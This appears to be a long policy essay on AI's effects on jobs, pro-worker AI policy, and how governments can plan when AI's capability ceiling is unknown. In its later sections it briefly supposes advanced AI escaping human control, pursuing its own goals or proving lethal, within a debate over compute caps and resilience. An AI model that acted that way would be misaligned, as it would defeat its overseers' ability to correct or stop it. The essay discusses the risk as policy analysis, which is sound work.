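Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for AI's effects on employment in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment was therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

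Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also divided the occupations using Anthropic's two classes. Employment of young workers fell where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to complement their own work. This is the best evidence so far that the difference between augmentation and automation matters for jobs, but it is a correlation and relies on how one company's customers use one model.

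The economists call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The gap also shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education. It is unclear from the data whether AI is hurting graduates because it does the kind of work they trained for, or whether something else hurt them.

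Higher interest rates are the most common alternative explanation. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* objects that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, so AI is unlikely to be what weakened the job market. That is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole slowdown, but a general slowdown would not by itself explain a gap between workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

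A November report covers a larger group of workers with a cruder method. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, wrote it with RAISE US. *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (The Rockefeller Foundation, 2026) describes RAISE US as a non-profit that helps workers retrain and has backing from two dozen companies and philanthropies. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that path the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

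The 1.5 million "missing" jobs are the gap between the number of jobs counted and the number expected at an assumed growth rate. With 32 million jobs, assuming growth half a percentage point faster would add more than a million missing jobs over seven years. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, instead extends the trend of 2015 to 2019 and puts the shortfall in white-collar industries at about 3 million. Neither figure shows what caused the shortfall, and interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed, according to the November report. The report's data on job advertisements are more informative because they compare industries that use AI widely, where the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, with the broader economy, where it barely changed.

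Employers give a similar account. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. These companies had chosen to buy AI, so they are not typical, but they can explain why they hired fewer people.

### What AI companies say and what they do

In May 2026, Altman posted about building tools to augment people. Since then, OpenAI's research has moved at least partly toward replacing them. For example, the October mathematical manuscripts mostly came from single prompts.

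Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The 90% share doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has replaced human coding, because a tenth of 45 times the 2024 output is still 4.5 times that output. Engineers could in principle be writing more code by hand than they did in 2024, though in practice they increasingly direct Claude and review its work. The figures also don't measure how much of the code was worth writing.

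*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Sales staff closed more deals, engineers produced more code, and the same people produced more after they adopted new tools. By most definitions, AI has augmented these employees. Yet junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and managers now look more for judgement and independence than for technical skills. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

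So a company can augment its employees and still need fewer beginners. A promise to augment people is easy to keep if it covers only those who already have jobs. Neither company has said how many people it would hire, or at what level, if it kept the promise.

### Nine directions for policy

In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson list nine ways American governments could encourage AI that makes human expertise more valuable. These ways fall into roughly three groups.

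| What the government would change | Policy directions |
|---|---|
| What it pays for | Concentrate on health care and education; hire AI experts into government; award grants for pro-worker projects; hold prize competitions |
| What companies find profitable | Tax labour, equipment and software more evenly; enforce competition law so that other business models have a chance |
| Who controls skilled work | Give workers a say in how employers use AI; help them keep ownership of their expertise and creative output; loosen licensing rules |

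Some of these policies conflict. Looser licensing would let nurses with diagnostic tools do some of the work doctors do, and a doctors' association with more say over AI would probably oppose the change.

Illinois has taken the opposite approach to licensing. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative and some other supporting work. This is a very direct form of steering, since the law permits some uses of AI and bans others. It protects therapists' jobs however good AI becomes, but it also keeps AI therapy from patients who cannot afford a therapist.

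### How the tax lever works

American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages but none on software. Suppose a company can hire a worker for $100,000 a year or rent software that does the same job for $105,000. It can deduct either cost from its profits, which are taxed at a federal rate of 21%.

| | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or subscription | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | $0 |
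| Cost before corporate tax | $107,650 | $105,000 |
| Cost after the 21% deduction | about $85,040 | $82,950 |

Although the software costs $5,000 more than the worker's salary, the company saves about $2,100 by choosing it. Without the payroll tax, the worker would cost $79,000 after the deduction and would keep the job. The worker's own payroll and income taxes widen the gap, because they raise the salary needed to attract someone. Acemoglu and his co-authors want to bring the taxes on hiring and training closer to those on equipment and software.

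Governments could do this by taxing software more or by taxing labour less. The tax office cannot easily tell a program that replaces a mechanic from one that helps the mechanic find faults, so a software tax would raise the price of both. Lower payroll taxes avoid this problem, because only companies that employ people benefit. But payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, the American state pension, so the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

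Congress has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law passed in July 2025, permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment and of software development in the United States in the first year. Companies could already deduct software subscriptions immediately, so the change mainly benefits those that buy chips or write their own programs.

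Even a large tax change would matter only while people and software cost about the same. Suppose that taxes now lead employers to choose software even when it costs up to 25% more than a worker before tax, and that the government removes this advantage. If the cost of the software falls by 20% a year, the worker keeps the job for one extra year. If it falls fourfold a year, the slowest decline the DeepMind report gives for the computing cost of a given AI task, the worker keeps it for about two extra months. Installing and supervising the software also cost money, and those costs fall more slowly, so the true delay is probably longer than two months. Still, a tax change would have the most effect where AI stays expensive or unreliable, which is where jobs are least in danger.

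### Purchasing, research and worker voice

Governments pay for most schooling and much of health care, so they can influence AI in these fields as customers. A school system could refuse to buy a tutoring program unless trials showed that teachers using it did better than either teachers or the program alone. Such a rule would also have to cover the case where the program alone did best. The federal purchasing rules issued in April 2025 mainly cover other matters, such as cost, privacy and avoiding dependence on a single supplier.

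For research, Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend prize competitions like those of DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its best-known prize was for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no entrant got further than about seven miles across the Mojave Desert, but the following year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The contest shows that public money can speed up progress in a chosen direction, though here the direction was automation. Finishing the course was also a clear test of success. A prize for pro-worker AI would need a different test, because a tool's effect on wages may take years to appear and, as Tadepalli argues, depends on demand. Judges could score each tool on what people can do with it that neither could do alone, which researchers can measure in weeks. Unger and Narayanan's white-box agents would be an obvious candidate for such funding.

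Workers have gained some say over how employers use AI without new laws. Video game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost a year, and in July 2025 they approved a contract that requires employers to get performers' consent before using AI replicas of their voices or movements. The contract also discourages what Acemoglu and his co-authors call "expertise theft". But unions and works councils represent people who have jobs, so they may do less for young people who have not been hired, the group with the clearest employment losses so far.

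Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would worry less about the design of AI and more about demand for workers. In a recent essay quoted by Irwin and Brown, he argues for full employment instead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where needs go unmet. This would help young people whom employers are no longer hiring, and it doesn't require officials to predict which tools will be good for workers. But it would work only if there is enough useful work that people do well, or if voters are willing to pay people to do it anyway.

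### Whether steering survives competition

Mechanize's founders disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether full automation is desirable, but both groups expect anyone who holds back from it to lose to competitors. This is often true for a single company, but a tax or law applies to its domestic rivals too, so no company loses business to them by obeying it.

Competition between countries is harder to deal with, and it affects some work much more than other work. A hospital in Ohio that keeps its nurses will not lose patients to one in Singapore, and a primary school that keeps its teachers will not lose pupils to one abroad. Acemoglu and his co-authors chose health care and education because opportunities for pro-worker AI are already plentiful there, but these fields are also among the most sheltered from foreign competition. Software, accounting and customer service can easily move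 abroad. A country that insisted on human workers in those industries would also have to restrict imports, or accept that its policy would cover only its own shrinking share of the work.

How much a country gives up by limiting automation also depends on how capable AI becomes. If automation makes a service 5% cheaper, voters may accept the higher price to keep the jobs. If it makes the service 90% cheaper, or a medical treatment much safer, they will probably want the automation. A government could still restrict it, but would need a better reason than protecting wages.

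### What solar power shows

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) cites renewable energy as a precedent for changing the direction of a technology against market prices. Governments paid for solar research from the 1970s, when the panels were far too expensive for ordinary use. In 2000, Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity, for 20 years and passed the cost on to electricity customers.

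The guarantee created a market, and manufacturers learned by supplying it. Each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut their price by roughly 20%, so after ten doublings the price is about 11% (0.8^10) of what it was. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attributed the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012 to research and, increasingly after 2001, to larger factories. They concluded that policies to expand the market played a key role in both.

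International competition helped this policy. Chinese companies built huge factories to supply the subsidised buyers in Germany and elsewhere, and the cheaper panels then sold in countries that had never paid a subsidy. But Germany did not keep the industry. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. If a country paid to develop pro-worker AI, most of the benefit might likewise go elsewhere. That is a reason for governments to share the cost, but not to think the policy would fail.

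The comparison is weaker in other respects. Germany knew what it was paying for because electricity meters show exactly how much power a panel has produced, but no meter measures whether a tool has made a worker's expertise more valuable. Money spent on solar panels also doesn't improve coal plants, whereas the same AI model can both advise engineers and replace them, so a subsidy for augmentation may also pay for better automation.

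Once solar panels were cheap, people bought them without a subsidy. Pro-worker tools might also become good enough to sell without one, especially where people keep adding something to what AI can do. If AI improves until people add nothing, the tools would need more support each year. There is also less time to develop them. Solar power took about four decades to go from publicly funded research to competing on price, while the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months.

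World coal use reached a record in 2024, despite two decades of rapid growth in cheap solar power, because demand for energy also grew. Similarly, governments that pay for AI to augment people could get much more augmentation and just as much automation, unless they also make automation more expensive.

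## How to plan when the ceiling is unknown

Governments have to set budgets, training places and safety rules before anyone knows how capable AI will become. The Asilomar principle is to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits, but it doesn't cover how much to spend preparing for the possibility that the limit is far above human ability.

### A threshold for preparing

Let *p* be the chance that AI goes far beyond people, *C* the cost of preparing for it, and *L* the loss that the preparation would avert if it happened. Preparing costs *C* in every case and saves *L* with probability *p*, so on average it pays when

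*p* > *C* / *L*

To illustrate how capability caution can guide a decision, suppose preparing costs $1 billion and would avert a $50 billion loss if AI keeps advancing. Preparing is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that AI keeps advancing, is above 2%. A minister who is 95% sure that AI will level off should still prepare, because the remaining 5% exceeds that threshold. The minister doesn't need an exact value of *p*, since an estimate of 60% would lead to the same decision.

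The rule breaks down when *L* is enormous. If *L* is the loss from human extinction, counting everyone who might otherwise have lived, it could be a quadrillion times *C*. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of extinction would then justify almost any precaution, including precautions that contradict each other.

A huge *L* matters less if a precaution can backfire. Suppose the precaution averts the loss with probability *q* and otherwise causes an equally large one. The expected saving is *pL*(2*q* − 1). If *q* is 50%, the saving is zero however large *L* is. If *q* is 60%, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 10%.

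Preparation can also do harm, *H*, if AI never goes far beyond people. Preparing now is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds (*C* + *H*) / (*L* + *H*).

| Harm done if AI stays closer to human level (*H*) | Threshold, with *C* = 1 and *L* = 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 51% |

Much of the quarrel over AI policy is about *H*, even when the two sides appear to be arguing about *p*.

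### Resilience or prevention

In their essay for Knight Columbia, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think *H* is large for nonproliferation policies, which try to limit who can have powerful AI. Examples include licences for developers, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If superintelligence is coming, these policies help because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. If AI is an ordinary technology, the same policies reduce competition and leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw exposes them all. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restricting expertise to a few companies would also leave only their own staff with the deep access that safety research needs.

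Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. They expect several measures to help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. They would also promote competition, open models and a variety of regulators, but they concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise caution and readiness to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

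Narayanan and Kapoor would not use the threshold rule at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no precise model for calculating the odds of one. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

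The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a less speculative risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators still thought a very bad pandemic was unlikely but could not say exactly why. It complains that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain of safety.

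On this point the reply is convincing. A government that declines to estimate *p* still has to decide, and its decision implies a value.

The argument about side effects is more evenly balanced. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies unregulated. It favours rules for the leading companies and treaties between countries, which it expects to limit the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. These measures would probably have a smaller *H* than a general licensing system, but the treaties would need rival governments to agree. The group also doubts that resilience would be enough against AI that pursues its own goals, because defenders would rely on AI with the same fault.

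Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL and places it on a chart with two axes. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. One corner holds people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck, including many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. The opposite corner holds people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

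STABL's position takes both AI's potential and the obstacles to it seriously. In medicine, an enthusiast might say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about trials, but then ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in simulation and how regulators could work differently.

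They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. So their case for resilience depends on institutions changing slowly enough for people to prepare, not on a ceiling. Forecasters disagree widely about how much time there is.

### How far the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's standing panel. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by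 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2047.

Multiplying the expert figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AI far more capable than people is harder to achieve than AGI, so its *p* should be lower for any given date. If it were a quarter as likely as AGI by 2039, *p* would be 5%. In the example above, that would justify a precaution with no side effects, but not one with an *H* of 5.

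Others expect much shorter timelines. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gave a range of 2028 to 2050 and a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

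Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given the first milestone only a 50% chance of coming before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. A plan that relies on such a forecast is fragile, because one report can change the forecast that much.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three standard benchmarks too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated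 it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that only company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades predictions about AI, seems to show the opposite, because four of the five it had settled by September were misses. But it picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. A planner could reasonably move the panel's dates earlier, though nobody knows by how much.

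### Planning without a point forecast

Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, forecast errors grow so fast that the forecast's median may be a poor guide to decisions. Planners can use other methods instead of relying on the median.

The simplest approach is to begin with measures that help in every scenario. The two camps already agree on several, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Many of these would be useful even without superintelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A measure that would reliably prevent such an event is worth paying for at up to about 60% of the loss. But measures that help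 in every scenario tend to be modest. This approach excludes anything too expensive to justify if AI levelled off, and some of those measures may be necessary if it doesn't.

Planners can also test a policy against a set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The evidence leaves all four plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses these scenarios, neither electricity nor chip production is likely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, but it is much less certain that investors will keep paying. A sharp fall in investment would therefore be an early sign of one of the slower scenarios.

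The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes into more detail about jobs. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability and labour displacement.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 |

In a fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and displacement is widespread. In the other four, AI capability is a poor predictor of how many people lose their jobs. Open Frontier has weaker AI than Augmented Growth but displaces more workers, because employers in the most exposed sectors use cheap open models to replace junior staff. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks.

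A finance ministry might use the set by testing its plan to fund pensions from wage taxes against each row. The plan would still work in Slow Burn. In Transformation Economy, wage-tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises, so the ministry would want another source of revenue ready before 2030.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which leaves officials free to plan for whichever one suits them. Scenarios also go out of date. In the slowest ones, published in June, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. By October a model had solved open mathematical problems from single prompts, so in mathematics at least, AI had already passed the set's low case for 2030. The OECD's scenarios include a true stall, but this set does not, since even its lowest capability score assumes AI substantially better than today's.

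A third method is to commit in advance to act when AI reaches a measured level of capability. For example, a government could require developers to pass an outside security inspection once their models complete month-long software tasks. People who disagree about whether AI will reach that level can still agree on what to do if it does. If AI levels off first, nobody has to pay for the inspections.

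The difficult part is lead time. Suppose the inspections take 18 months to set up and must be ready when models can complete tasks that take a working month, or 160 hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the length of task models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate it grows about sixfold in 18 months, so the government should start when models reach 27 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's more recent figure, it grows 32-fold, and the government should start at five hours. Public models have already reached 27 hours, so the government would have to start now on the older trend and is late on the newer one.

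Such commitments also need a reliable test and someone who can enforce them. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in use. Many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to require risk management by law. Without enforcement, a company may rewrite its own commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

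### Imposing a ceiling

Some people would rather set a limit on AI than plan around an unknown one. Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human* proposes to bar AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, because such a system could replace people and might escape their control. Rules could still allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a chatbot that only answers questions, which is general but passive. Aguirre also wants to cap computing power, require developers to account for the computing they use, and hold them strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems.

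About 100,000 H100 chips would reach Aguirre's example cap on the speed of a running system, and at that speed they would use up his training cap of 10^27 operations in about 116 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that current growth would produce training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, or 200 times Aguirre's training cap, so the cap would change what companies do.

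Better software would steadily weaken a cap on computing power. If software needs a third as much computing power each year as it did the year before, then after ten years a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^22. A single H100 running at full speed could do that in just over six months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and eventually inspect very small computers. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to monitoring data centres in general. They expect keeping restrictions effective to require increasingly draconian measures.

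Computing power is also a crude measure of what the proposal is meant to prevent. A user can make a general but passive model autonomous by connecting it to other software, as happened with language models. Many small systems that each obey the cap might together do what no single system under the cap could. A cap in one country does little if another country ignores it, so Aguirre's plan needs an agreement between at least the United States and China, and ways to check that both keep it.

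Even if everyone complies with the limits, patients will die waiting for cures if more capable AI would have found them sooner. Aguirre thinks tools within the limits could deliver most of the benefits, which is plausible for narrow scientific problems but harder to judge for the rest.

The best argument for a cap is that governments can lift it later, whereas releasing a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals may be impossible to undo. MIRI expects that outcome to be lethal. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In terms of the threshold, a global cap has a high *C*, a high *H* and possibly a very high *L*, so people's views of it depend on *p* far more than their views of incident reporting do. Even a cap that held for only five or ten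 years could be useful, because it would give people time to build resilience.

### Training doctors under three ceilings

A health service has to plan before anyone knows whether AI has a ceiling. If it takes 15 years to turn a new medical student into an experienced radiologist, students who start in 2026 will be ready in 2041. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

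If the ceiling is low, AI reads most scans well but needs a radiologist to check it, and the service needs 100 new radiologists from this year's students. If the ceiling is in the middle, AI handles routine scans alone, and the service needs 60 for difficult cases and procedures. If the ceiling is high, AI is better at all the reading, and the service needs 20 for procedures, patients who want a person, and days when the system fails. This example counts each unneeded radiologist as a loss of one unit and each missing one as a loss of three, because patients wait and a replacement takes 15 years.

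| Plan | Low ceiling | Middle ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train 100 radiologists | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Train 60 | 120 | 0 | 40 |
| Train 20 | 240 | 120 | 0 |
| Train 100 doctors broadly and let them specialise late | 10 | 20 | 30 |

For the plan in the last row, broader training is assumed to cost 10 units in total, and moving an unneeded radiologist into other medical work is assumed to cost a quarter of a unit. This plan never costs more than 30 units, though under every ceiling some other plan is better. A service that was nearly certain of the ceiling would choose a different plan.

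The result depends on there being other medical work to move to. If AI took over that work too, the last plan would cost 90 under a high ceiling, slightly more than training 100 radiologists in the usual way. Both plans would still cost far less than training 20 and finding that the ceiling was low.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. A country that had followed his advice would face a gap in its supply of new radiologists from about 2031.

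Late specialisation also lets the service decide now to cut radiology places once trials show, for several diseases and in more than one country, that AI alone does as well as AI with a radiologist. If the service reviewed the evidence each year before students chose a speciality, it would be deciding about half as far ahead.

The service shouldn't let hiring alone set the number of training places. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, employers in many sectors stop recruiting beginners while still wanting experienced staff, then run short as those staff leave. In its Augmented Growth scenario, people stay in their jobs, but many lose skills and struggle when the AI fails. Doctors are also using AI without waiting for hospitals to decide on it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Under all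 three ceilings the service needs some radiologists who can read a scan unaided, so trainees should learn to do that before they get the software.
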